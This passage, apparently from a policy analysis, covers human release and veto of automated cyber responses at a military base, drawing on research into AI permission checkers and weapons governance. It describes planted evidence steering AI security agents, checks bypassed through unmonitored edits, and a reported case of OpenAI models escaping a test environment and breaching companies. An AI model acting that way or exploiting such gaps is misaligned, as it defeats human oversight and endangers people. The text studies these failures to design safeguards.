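Restarting the cooling controller (c) and opening the breaker (e) need a commander's decision in both peacetime and wartime, because both can have physical effects. The commander can release either response, and can veto one that would otherwise run.

### Why release and veto need different safeguards

A mistaken release can spoil medicine or kill someone, while a mistaken veto leaves an attack unanswered. If the commander does nothing, a flagged restart waits, but under the default rules the software disconnects an infected laptop within a second. A veto therefore has to arrive very quickly, and often it can only undo what the software has already done. Because physical effects may be permanent, the chance to veto them is not enough.

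A release should be hard to give by accident and hard to forge. It should name the officer, the exact command and its target, and it should expire. Suppose the commander releases the restart at 02:10, and at 02:12 the software disconnects the laptop that shows the night staff the temperature alarm. In the earlier forecast, losing the alarm made spoiled medicine twenty times as likely, so the restart is now much riskier than when the commander approved it.

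*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) handles this by separating what an agent may do in general from permission for one particular action, so a permission can become invalid while the general authority stays the same. Withdrawing an approval can advance a version number, which cancels permissions issued under the old number. The base could also advance the number whenever the forecast changes, which would send the restart back to the commander.

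A veto should be easy to use, and anyone on the watch could have one without having to explain their objection first. But *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) points out that a refusal is a veto only if it can block the path by which the action happens. An officer who sends "stop" to the planning software has no veto if that software can ignore the message. On the base, the stop command therefore has to go to the component that sends commands to equipment.

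Making vetoes easy has two drawbacks. An intruder with a stolen login could veto every defence, so each veto should alert a second officer and lapse unless that officer confirms it. Stopping a physical action halfway can also be worse than finishing it. If a veto arrives after the cooling controller shuts down but before it restarts, the compressor stays off. Engineers therefore need to list the points at which each physical command can safely stop.

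### Arkin's governor for lethal robots

The ethical governor that Prescott drew on comes from *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007), a technical report by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. By default, it withholds permission to fire. It grants permission only if the attack breaks none of the prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and at least one order requires the attack. The governor also estimates civilian harm and looks for a weapon and firing position that would reduce it. If it finds no acceptable combination, it blocks the attack.

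*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, reuses one of Arkin's examples. A drone is allowed to attack small enemy convoys inside designated zones. It finds one with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The convoy is a permitted target and is inside a designated zone, so checking only those two facts would let the drone fire. The governor also has to consider what is nearby.

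A human operator can override the governor in either direction. The override reverses whatever the governor has decided:

| Governor's decision | Operator's override | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not fire | Off | The robot holds fire |
| Do not fire | On | The robot fires |
| Fire | Off | The robot fires |
| Fire | On | The robot holds fire |

The second row is a release and the fourth is a veto. Using one switch for both would be dangerous on the base. If the commander pressed it to release the restart just as a new forecast led the assessor to clear the restart anyway, the switch would stop the action the commander wanted. Separate commands for "run this" and "stop this" avoid the problem.

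Arkin added a "responsibility advisor" to record who is accountable. Before a mission, it shows the operator the orders and limits in force and records who accepts them. If the governor later blocks a shot and the operator wants to fire anyway, the system explains the refusal and records any override. An investigator can then tell whether a death resulted from the mission's orders, the software or the operator's override.

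The base's scheme is stricter than Arkin's in one respect, because no commander can release a response that crosses a red line that nobody may waive, whereas Arkin's operator can order an attack that the governor has classified as unlawful. Arkin's approach lets the operator proceed when the software is wrong, for example when it has classed an enemy barracks as a school. The base has to correct the record before it can respond, which takes time but leaves evidence of who changed it.

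Arkin and colleagues have since begun working on how to decide where an autonomous weapon is fit for use. They plan to simulate many variants of a mission and score the weapon, where 0 means the proposed use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum, and higher numbers show how far it exceeds that minimum. The work is still in development and has no results. Scoring for a particular use would make sense for the assessor too, because an assessor that forecasts well for laptop disconnections may forecast poorly for refrigeration.

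### Two referrals from flag to decision

*Faramesh* (2026), a control system for AI agents, gives each proposed action a verdict of "permit", "defer" or "deny". A deferred action stays suspended until the system receives further input, such as a person's approval. Flagged responses (c) and (e) are suspended in the same way.

Suppose that at 02:10 the software proposes the restart because malware seems to be moving towards the clinic's equipment. If the malware could arrive by 02:40, and it takes five minutes to restart the controller and check the compressor, the commander has until 02:35 to decide. The screen should show that this deadline is a guess, since the fastest intruders move in seconds.

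Response (e) reaches the commander only after it passes the checks against limits that nobody may waive, such as those on civilian targets and essential services.

The commander might then see the following:

| | Restarting the controller (c) | Opening the breaker (e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | 1 in 1,100 chance of spoiled medicine, or 1 in 240 on the cautious estimate | The building loses power until someone closes the breaker, and people inside could be hurt |
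| Doubts | Nobody has restarted the controller since the intrusion began | How many people are inside, and whether the attackers have a generator |
| Red line | Damage to objects, and harm to people if patients need the medicine | Harm to people, and loss of function |
| Alternatives | Block office traffic to the controller, or move the medicine | Keep blocking the attackers' addresses |
| Time left | 25 minutes | No fixed deadline, but the attack continues |
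| Advisers | Duty nurse, refrigeration technician and network defender | Lawyer, intelligence officer and electrical engineer |
| If nobody answers | The request expires, and the software blocks office traffic to the controller and alerts the clinic | The request expires and the breaker stays closed |

Before deciding on the restart, the commander calls the clinic. The nurse reports that the store holds the base's insulin. The technician remembers that the controller has an unrecorded link to the file server, which is still shut down. The forecast was therefore far too low. The commander can now have the technician enter the temperature by hand, and can release the restart and ask the nurse to watch the thermometer.

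Without the call, the commander would have seen only the assessor's own mistake on the screen and might well have agreed with it.

Cutting the power at the breaker would not remove malware already on the base's machines, and the attackers may have a generator or open their laptops elsewhere. The forecast mainly describes harm, so the advisers also have to say what the response would achieve. If the gain is doubtful and people could be hurt, the commander should refuse.

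The system then records the proposal, everything on the screen, who gave advice, the decision and its reasons, and what happened afterwards. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a log for AI agents that stores each decision with a time and a digital signature, so later tampering could be detected. Such a log would show that the commander released the restart at 02:24, but it would include the reason only if the commander entered one. Even one sentence about the insulin and the hand-set temperature would help the next officer who faces the same request.

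### Oktenli's no-action default

In June 2026 Burak Oktenli, who studies authority in autonomous systems, published a proposal with West Point's Modern War Institute. American policy requires human judgment over the use of force, but Oktenli argued that the policy has no mechanism to guarantee that judgment. If a system acts by default and finishes before a person can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority.

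Oktenli wants the permission check to sit outside the AI system, at the point where the system acts. The reason is an intrusion disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used an AI model against roughly thirty organisations. They had misled the model into treating its work as part of an authorised defensive exercise. A separate check that takes no instructions from the model's conversation cannot be manipulated in the same way. Oktenli suggests anchoring the check in hardware that the AI system does not control.

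Before a high-stakes action, the system must also pause for a limited time and abort if authorisation does not arrive. It may act alone when the stakes are low and the action is reversible, such as collecting more sensor data. It hands the decision to a human when it has less reason to trust its inputs. *Before the Tool Call* contains a similar rule that denies a software agent's action if the agent's credentials have expired or the policy is unavailable. Oktenli gives no test results. Oktenli's main example is a loitering munition (a drone that circles before it strikes) near protected civilian infrastructure.

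Taking no action is a suitable default for the breaker because, if nobody answers, people keep their electricity and the base can still defend its own network. It also means that jamming the commander's telephone won't get an attacker's desired harmful response approved.

The default works less well for the restart. Suppose the malware has already reached the cooling controller and is running the compressor too fast, while the screen shows normal readings. Stuxnet did much the same to Iranian centrifuges. The compressor will break in ten minutes, and a restart from a clean copy would probably save it. The commander's line is down, the request expires after five minutes, and the software does nothing. The compressor breaks and the insulin spoils. The restart carried a small risk of the same loss, so the default made that loss much more likely.

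The base needs to choose a fallback for each physical response in advance. Oktenli could fairly reply that the rule is meant for irreversible action against a live target, and that a restart isn't an attack. But the scheme sends both kinds of response to the same commander, so it can't use one default for all of them.

The cooling controller's fallback could be to hand the compressor over to a mechanical thermostat that takes no commands from the network. The breaker's fallback would be to do nothing. Attackers may be able to trigger a fallback by cutting the commander's line, so each fallback has to be acceptable even if an attacker chooses when it happens. The thermostat is acceptable because the store stays cold whenever the switch happens. An automatic restart would not be acceptable until someone removed the controller's dependence on the file server.

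### Directive 3000.09 and its exemption for cyber systems

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve every shot. The directive also requires:

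- realistic testing against opponents who adapt;
- protection against tampering;
- screens that trained operators can readily understand, and clear ways to switch functions on and off;
- engagements that stay within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for more input.

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. A substantial change to a weapon's software or mission requires a new review. Some defensive systems are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised weapons that protect a base from attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle. These supervised weapons may select only equipment as targets, not people.

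The directive's requirements do not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The 2023 version kept this exclusion, which Väljataga and Liivoja described. A drone that chose and bombed the attackers' power supply would come under the directive, while software that opened breaker (e) probably would not, even though either could hurt people in the building. Other law and policy still apply to the software. The base could voluntarily apply the directive's requirements to any response with a physical effect, since few of them depend on how the weapon works.

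On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the Defense Secretary a week later, concerned that a rapid revision could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon appears not to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. It is unclear whether a new version would keep the cyber exclusion.

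Congress may add its own rule. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly put a provision in the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Such a rule would probably cover some uses of (e) but not the restart, even though spoiled insulin can kill.

Military doctrine is moving from having a human approve each action towards having a human able to veto actions that AI initiates. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting guidance that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In current practice, according to the guidance, a human initiates the action. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational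 decisions.

A veto is useful only if somebody is monitoring the system. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials who were building AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this, but monitoring is much harder to add once a system is finished.

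### Who answers for the result

A commander who releases an unlawful attack may be criminally liable in a different way from one who fails to stop it. Buchan and Tsagourias explain both kinds of liability in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020). Commanders are liable as perpetrators if they use an autonomous cyber weapon to kill protected civilians, or know that it will do so in the ordinary course of events. The International Criminal Court requires virtual certainty for this kind of knowledge, so a commander who released (e) after seeing a forecast of a 1 in 100 chance of a civilian death would not have it, though the release might be wrong for other reasons.

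The second route is command responsibility, which punishes commanders for failing to deal with their subordinates' crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, requires that:

1. the commander had effective control over the subordinates;
2. the commander knew of the crimes, or should have known, before or after they happened;
3. the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them, or to report them to the authorities.

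The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Courts developed these rules for soldiers, but Buchan and Tsagourias argue that they can also apply when the subordinate is a weapon, because it acts within the same system of orders, supervision and correction.

The commander's control is easiest to show when the software attacks only listed targets for a limited time, and the commander can watch it and switch it off. The base's default rules include these features. In exceptional cases, a programmer outside the chain of command could share responsibility with the commander, for instance if the programmer decides how the weapon will behave in each scenario and the commander decides only when to use it.

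"Should have known" is a demanding test. Commanders cannot plead that the technology was too complicated. They have to learn their weapon's limits, question the information it gives them and act on reports of defects. If the assessor mistook a civilian network for a military one in an exercise, the commander would be on notice before the next attack. Commanders who allow automatic updates also have to exclude any that might make the weapon less able to operate within the law. The international tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda applied a more lenient test, which required that some warning information was actually available to the commander.

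Buchan and Tsagourias find that command responsibility is harder to apply as weapons become more autonomous. A weapon may select and hit a target in nanoseconds, or send back more data than anyone can read. It may also enter a closed network, as Stuxnet did, where its commander cannot reach it. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that the commander might then have to warn the enemy that the weapon is on its network. If the software pursues a goal outside its orders, the commander lacks effective control and command responsibility does not arise.

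Their partial answer is that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon where it is untested, unpredictable and out of reach, so the fault may lie in the decision to deploy it. This argument works well for a base that switches on default rules it has never tried, but it is less convincing when the rules were sound and the network later changed without anyone's knowledge.

Another difficulty is that software has no guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias think it is enough that the weapon does the prohibited act, such as directly attacking a civilian network, because the commander is punished for neglecting a duty, not for the weapon's crime, but courts might disagree. Courts have also declined to hold commanders responsible for crimes committed before they took over, whereas Buchan and Tsagourias want a new commander to reassess or withdraw a weapon known to have committed one. On the base,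 the officer who takes over the watch should at least see which responses are running, which requests are pending and which rules have recently gone wrong.

The doctrine covers only international crimes. If a release spoils the base's own insulin and a soldier dies, the case falls under military discipline or ordinary law. In a war crimes case, the referral record can help or hurt the commander, because a clear forecast on the screen is evidence that the commander knew the likely effects, and an unreadable one is evidence that they did not. Commanders therefore have some reason to prefer vague warnings, though the "should have known" test helps remove that incentive.

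### Whether people correct a machine's advice

Human review protects people only if reviewers notice when the forecast is wrong. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) studied this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice described as coming from a human analyst or an AI system. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, varied with participants' knowledge of AI. Those with the least experience slightly distrusted AI, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course on AI could therefore make a commander's judgment worse.

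Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a more extreme test in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their 558 participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then decided whether to fire a missile at one of the targets. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice contained no information. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

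Unlike those two studies, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested professionals doing their usual work. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
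| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, but when a suggestion was wrong, even the best group followed it or made some other mistake more than half the time. If commanders did equally badly, they would release most of the harmful responses for which the assessor had forecast a low risk.

These percentages don't transfer directly to the base. A radiologist has only the scan and the suggestion, while a commander can call the clinic. The assessor's flag also makes a reviewer more likely to refuse, so the bias may sometimes block a useful restart instead of allowing a harmful one. The greatest danger is a flag shown with a reassuring number, such as 1 in 1,100. No one appears to have published an experiment on commanders who review cyber responses during an attack.

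### Keeping review from becoming a formality

Critics argue that a human decision can remain a formal requirement after it has stopped affecting the outcome. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes how fast operations leave people less time to reflect, while AI systems influence the decision by ranking and framing information. *Synthesized Command & Control* proposes building the commander's intent and limits into the system instead of relying on occasional human intervention, which is close to Kott's view.

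The criticism is convincing for a watch officer who has to clear about 200 flags a day, but weaker for a commander who sees a few physical responses a week and can ask about each one. Whether review is genuine therefore depends largely on how many cases reach the reviewer and what the reviewer can find out about them.

In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the American policy group ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system attacks people. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to time-critical defences. Five seconds might prevent a reflexive press of a button, but it is too short to find out what is in the medicine store. For (c), the base could instead require the commander to enter one fact that was not on the screen, such as the nurse's answer about the insulin. This would take longer, but a reviewer who had only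 glanced at the forecast could not easily supply that fact.

A workload limit would help officers manage the volume of cases. At three minutes a case, an officer could review 20 an hour, so the base might set the limit at ten and send any others to a second officer. Attackers could use up the limit with harmless flags, so the base should reserve one reviewer for physical effects. A full queue should never count as approval. When all reviewers are busy, each response goes to the fallback chosen for it.

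Test cases can measure whether reviewers are paying attention. The system would occasionally show the commander an invented proposal with a mistake in its forecast, and would block it from running if the commander released it. Rare problems are easy to overlook. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Adding test cases makes flawed proposals less rare, so it may improve attention as well as measure it.

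The measurements would be rough. If a commander catches 18 of 20 planted mistakes, the estimated rate is 90%, but the base can be 95% confident only that the true rate is at least 72%. Twenty three-minute tests would take an hour a month, and after a year the estimate would be much better. The tests should not run during a real attack, when an hour of false problems could do serious harm.

Communications can also fail, leaving the commander unable to decide. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* proposes that commanders divide a drone's operating area into cells and set in advance how much autonomy the drone has in each, for a limited time. A cell with no civilians or friendly forces could permit a wider range of attacks. The base could set similar limits in advance for its own systems. If communications fail, the clinic's duty officer might have authority to release the restart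 for the next four hours, because that officer knows what is in the store and can watch the thermometer. Nobody would receive authority to open breaker (e), because that action can wait.

The end of an outage needs as much care as its start. Another article for the Modern War Institute describes an autonomous weapon that correctly reduces its own permissions when its link and navigation fail. When one signal briefly recovers, it is unclear whether the software should restore its wider permissions, because an attacker might have produced that signal. Similarly, if the commander's line to the base comes back for a few seconds and a voice orders the breaker opened, the duty officer should call back on another line before anyone touches the breaker.

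## How the assessor fails, and what tests show

A forged order to open the breaker would deceive the duty officer, but the assessor can also fail before anyone has to decide. It misses harms and flags harmless responses for five main reasons, each of which causes a different part of the scheme to fail.

| Cause | What breaks | What an observer would see | Main safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
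| An incomplete picture of the network | The dependency graph behind the forecast | A response with a low forecast risk, then a fault in equipment the forecast left out | Sensors that do not depend on the inventory |
| Conditions unlike those of training | The forecast's probabilities and the threshold | Far more responses than usual, or alerts of an unfamiliar kind | Fewer automatic actions until people have checked |
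| False inputs from an attacker | The evidence and labels that the rules rely on | Two sources that disagree, or nothing unusual at all | An assessor separate from the proposing software, with its own sources |
| A provoked response | The default rules, although they work as written | Well-supported responses that keep hurting the base | Rate limits and lists of protected services |
| A flood of flags | Human review | A growing queue and faster approvals | A reserved reviewer and a limit on each officer's cases |

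### What the assessor cannot see

The forgotten link between the cooling controller and the file server is a gap in the dependency graph. Monitoring has gaps as well. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026), by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army's Cyber Institute, sets out a research agenda for AI agents in attack and defence. It points out that popular simulators assume complete information about the network, while real defenders' information is partial, noisy and often delayed.

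*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a replica network of 37 virtual machines. Some alerts arrived late, and some commands to shut a machine down were lost in traffic after the system had recorded them. An assessor that relied on such a record would treat a machine as offline while it was still online. The assessor should confirm each action through a source other than the software that ordered it.

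A check also fails if some actions never reach it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a language model checks the agent's actions before they run. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested this mode on tasks whose instructions left the scope or the risk unclear. The system missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have stopped (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones (20%), according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The published rates imply that 51 of the missed actions never reached the checking model, partly because the system did not monitor edits to files. On the base, a maintenance tool that sends commands straight to the controllers would bypass the check in the same way. An observer would find physical effects with no matching entry in the log.

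Even a complete record of commands would not be enough to judge whether a response is physically safe. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of checks on robots and similar systems, explains that an instruction can sound harmless and comply with policy but still produce an unsafe movement. Similarly, the assessor could not tell from the command "restart the cooling controller" that the store is getting warm, though a thermometer that is not on the network would show it.

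### When the network differs from the simulator

Much automated defence software learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward for good results. It usually learns in a simulator, because experiments on a working network can disrupt it. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) instead trains its software on an imitation network with real programs and simulated users. This is closer to a working network than a simulator is, but it still leaves out real users and attackers.

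Dotterrer and colleagues describe two further problems with learned defences. Many accept a fixed number of inputs and choose from a fixed list of actions, so a computer network of a different size can require retraining. They also store what they have learned in neural network weights that people cannot readily interpret. If such software isolates a laptop, an operator may not be able to tell whether it reacted to malware or repeated behaviour it learned in the simulator. Methods for explaining these decisions exist, but nobody has validated one in operational defence. This is a good reason to build the assessor from a readable graph and rules, even if the software that proposes responses is opaque.

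Nyberg and colleagues avoided the fixed inputs by describing the network as a database of machines and their relations. They trained agents in a simulator, then let them defend the replica for two hours at a time against an automated attacker. The agents could wait, shut a machine down, or cut it off from other parts of the network. The score combined penalties for the intrusion and for lost services.

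Removing a few machines did not significantly affect the agents. Simulated office workers caused much more trouble. Their emails and remote log-ins raised the rate of false alerts from 1.7% to 3.3% for each type of attack step at each check. The table gives average costs with these workers present; lower is better.

| Defender | Wide-ranging attacker | Focused attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody responds | 10,875 | 2,883 |
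| Fixed rule that answers every alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Agent trained without errors in its alerts | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Agent trained with some errors in its alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

Against the focused attacker, doing nothing scored better than any of the software, because needless shutdowns did more damage than the intrusion. Even for the better agent, 72% of the penalty came from its own responses. The human results come from only five people, and the scoring put a high value on keeping services running. Still, the software's main weakness was reacting to false alerts, which is the mistake an assessor is supposed to stop.

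Training with some false and missing alerts made the agent more restrained, so the base should also calibrate its assessor on data with similar errors. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for breaking down the interface between a training environment and a real system, which the base could use to list what its simulator leaves out. If live alerts stop resembling the calibration data, the software could keep blocking addresses (a) but send decisions on disconnecting laptops (b) to the watch officer.

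### Planted evidence and provoked responses

Attackers can write some of what the defence software reads. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) gave language models a search tool and placed one false item at the top of the results. Accuracy fell sharply for every frontier model in the test, although true sources were available. The models did not search noticeably more than usual, and their confidence stayed high. A rule that flags only low-confidence forecasts would miss this kind of deception.

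*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each. The models read logs, alerts and emails, including material the attacker had planted, and could isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset an account. They identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they also took at least one wrong action in 45% to 82.5% of the incidents, depending on the model. They had consulted trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their actions. Planted text that suited the situation influenced their actions in 15% to 25% of incidents, while cruder attempts succeeded in at most 7%. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the rates are probably out of date.

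Attackers can exploit software that acts this readily. If they want to silence the temperature alarm, they can make the laptop that displays it look infected and let the base disconnect it. Each log entry would look correct, and only the pattern of responses might seem odd. A rule against isolating a machine without trusted evidence about it would prevent some of these attacks. If the attackers had really infected the laptop, the rule would not help, and the base would have to rely on its protected list and on a forecast that combines the response with other recent steps.

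A rate limit of five disconnected laptops caps the damage from provocation, but it also leaves a sixth infected laptop online. Reaching the limit should therefore trigger an immediate call to the watch officer.

Separating the assessor from the proposing software also protects against planted text if the two use different sources. Dotterrer and colleagues explain that a language model processes instructions and data as one stream, so it has no principled way to tell them apart. If both programs read the same emails, one message could mislead both.

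Newer models resist planted instructions better. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an outside test of 72 scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against Anthropic's Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 models in auto mode. But the testers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, so the result does not show how well the newer ones would resist an opponent who adapts to them.

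### Tired reviewers and failed reviews

Anthropic also measured how well people catch dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. At three minutes per flag, a reviewer on the base would reach the fiftieth flag after two and a half hours.

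The company was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on projects they cared about. A watch officer who knows that a release could spoil insulin would probably be more careful. But the decline during a session is a warning for any scheme that sends people long runs of mostly harmless flags. In ordinary use, people rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented but only 3% of its single requests. Some of those rejections were surely a matter of taste, but the difference gives the base another reason to show officers a complete plan.

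Auto mode returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. That suits a programmer at a desk, but on the base it would send people the most cases when they were already overloaded. The fallbacks chosen in advance avoid this problem.

Flags can also pile up because the assessor fails to give an answer. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that review requests, keeping each operation the same and changing only the evidence of permission. A refund, for example, might be allowed while a delegation was active and forbidden after someone withdrew it.

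With one demanding answer format, a small model let none of the 80 forbidden requests through, but it refused only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 because it could not use the model's answer. Only ten of the 80 permitted requests went ahead. Enforcing the format raised that number to 71, and still no forbidden request was approved. A display that counted only blocked requests would make a broken assessor look cautious, so the log needs a separate entry for "no usable answer".

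In a larger set of 1,215 requests, adding a second model as a reviewer removed the only wrong approval but also rejected 171 permitted requests. On the base, people would have to review those wrongly flagged requests.

### Language models as assessors

Most military tests of language models cover recalling rules or choosing actions, neither of which is an assessor's job. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best model scored 95.4%, and most of the models were already old. A model that knows the rule against excessive civilian harm may still not know what a particular circuit breaker supplies with power.

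Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied how models choose targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each ran 30 simulated crises, 90 in all. In each crisis, one model played six invented countries for 14 turns, and each country could take three actions a turn from a list of 30. Drinkall measured:

- the number of strikes on civilian targets, such as hospitals;
- the number of strikes on dual-use targets, such as power stations;
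- the average expected civilian casualties per civilian or dual-use strike;
- the highest expected casualties from any one of these strikes in each simulation.

Gemini struck a civilian target in 16.7% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama in 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Across all three models, average expected casualties per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The casualty values came from averages of past incidents and are useful only for comparing models.

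Half of the available actions were military strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have encouraged aggression. The study also did not compare the models with humans. A simulation allowed up to 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 actions, so Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes were about 1.4% of the possible total. The breach rates per simulation are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would err on a single proposal. The study tested models that choose military actions rather than check cyber responses, and newer models have superseded all three. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) supports its finding that models differ sharply. In that paper's simulated nuclear crises, only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war.

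*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945. Where a legal limit applied, Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92.0% of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85.0%. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied 31% to 38.5% of the time, and 7.5% to 14.5% after heavy compression to save memory. The small models' results matter for the jammed vehicle described earlier because it could not reach a large model over the radio.

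Conflicting information did more harm than missing information. The best model's decision quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40% of the information was missing, and to 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced the same share. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction. A fixed rule, rather than the model, should therefore flag any response for which two sources disagree.

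Li and colleagues also used models to judge whether 27 decisions were lawful, which is closer to an assessor's work. The published percentages imply that 13 were lawful and 14 were not. With a checklist written by military lawyers, Opus 4.6 missed two of the unlawful decisions and flagged no lawful ones. Using its own judgment, it missed four and wrongly flagged two. This is too few cases to establish an error rate, but the results favour giving a model specific questions to answer.

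Checking permissions seems to be the easier part. In Jing and colleagues' larger set, the best model wrongly approved one of 448 forbidden requests and wrongly rejected ten of 767 permitted ones. But ordinary policy software had supplied the correct answers the model was scored against, so a base that keeps its permissions as formal rules does not need a language model to apply them.

The hardest cases for a model look routine. Auto mode missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, but 81% of the actions it should have stopped in the independent test reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. The independent test used an older model, which explains some of the difference, but it also used commands whose scope was unclear. The restart in (c) is more like those commands than the clearly dangerous ones. More information about the surroundings can help. When the safety company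 Apollo Research attacked auto mode, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the checking model more context, and its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

### A test of the whole scheme

To measure the scheme, the base would need a replica with real operational technology. It could connect a spare cooling controller to a refrigerator full of water bottles and wire a breaker to a row of lamps. It could restore the computers to a saved state before each trial, as in Nyberg and colleagues' experiment, but the refrigerator would need time to cool down.

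Engineers could then label each proposal by running it and recording what happened. Many proposals should come in pairs that use the same command under different conditions, such as a restart with the file server on and another with it off. An assessor that flags every restart would get one proposal in each pair wrong. Lawyers would label the legal limits separately, without seeing one another's answers. *OSGuard* (2026) applies the same check to labelled single actions and during complete tasks. The base could do this too, since some errors appear only when an agent revises a blocked plan.

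The results should list missed harms, false flags, failures to answer and harm that occurred during a wait separately, because a single total can hide the important errors. *OpenSec* capped its penalties for wrong actions and had none for failing to contain an attack. As a result, the two models with the most wrong actions received the highest total scores. The base should also compare the scheme with doing nothing and with flagging everything. To show that the assessor misses fewer than 1% of harmful responses, the base would need to test it on about 300 harmful proposals without a miss.

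The opponents should know the default rules, watch how the base responds and get several rounds to adapt. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (2026) uses an attacker that must adapt to isolated machines and decoys, but only in a simulator. The base's opponents should also include AI agents. Dotterrer and colleagues judged that fully autonomous attacks on sophisticated opponents were not yet possible. That judgment now looks too confident. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes how OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an evaluation in the summer of 2026 and used previously unknown vulnerabilities to breach other companies. The article calls for testing on realistic and highly secure ranges before any deployment, and the replica would need the same isolation.

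Tests should have real watch officers review the assessor's flags over full shifts, with a telephone, a deadline and bursts of attacks. Comparing the officers alone, the assessor alone and both together would show whether the assessor improves the officers' decisions or only persuades the officers to agree with it.

| Study | Labelled cases | Realistic network | Both kinds of error | Opponent that adapts | Human reviewers |
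| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nyberg and colleagues | Log of what the attacker achieved | Yes, without operational technology | Measured as costs | Automated, with two set strategies | Five people defended, but nobody reviewed proposals |
| Barnes | Yes | Simulated logs and emails | Yes, but no penalty for missed containment | Language model with limited choices | None |
| Jing and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | None |
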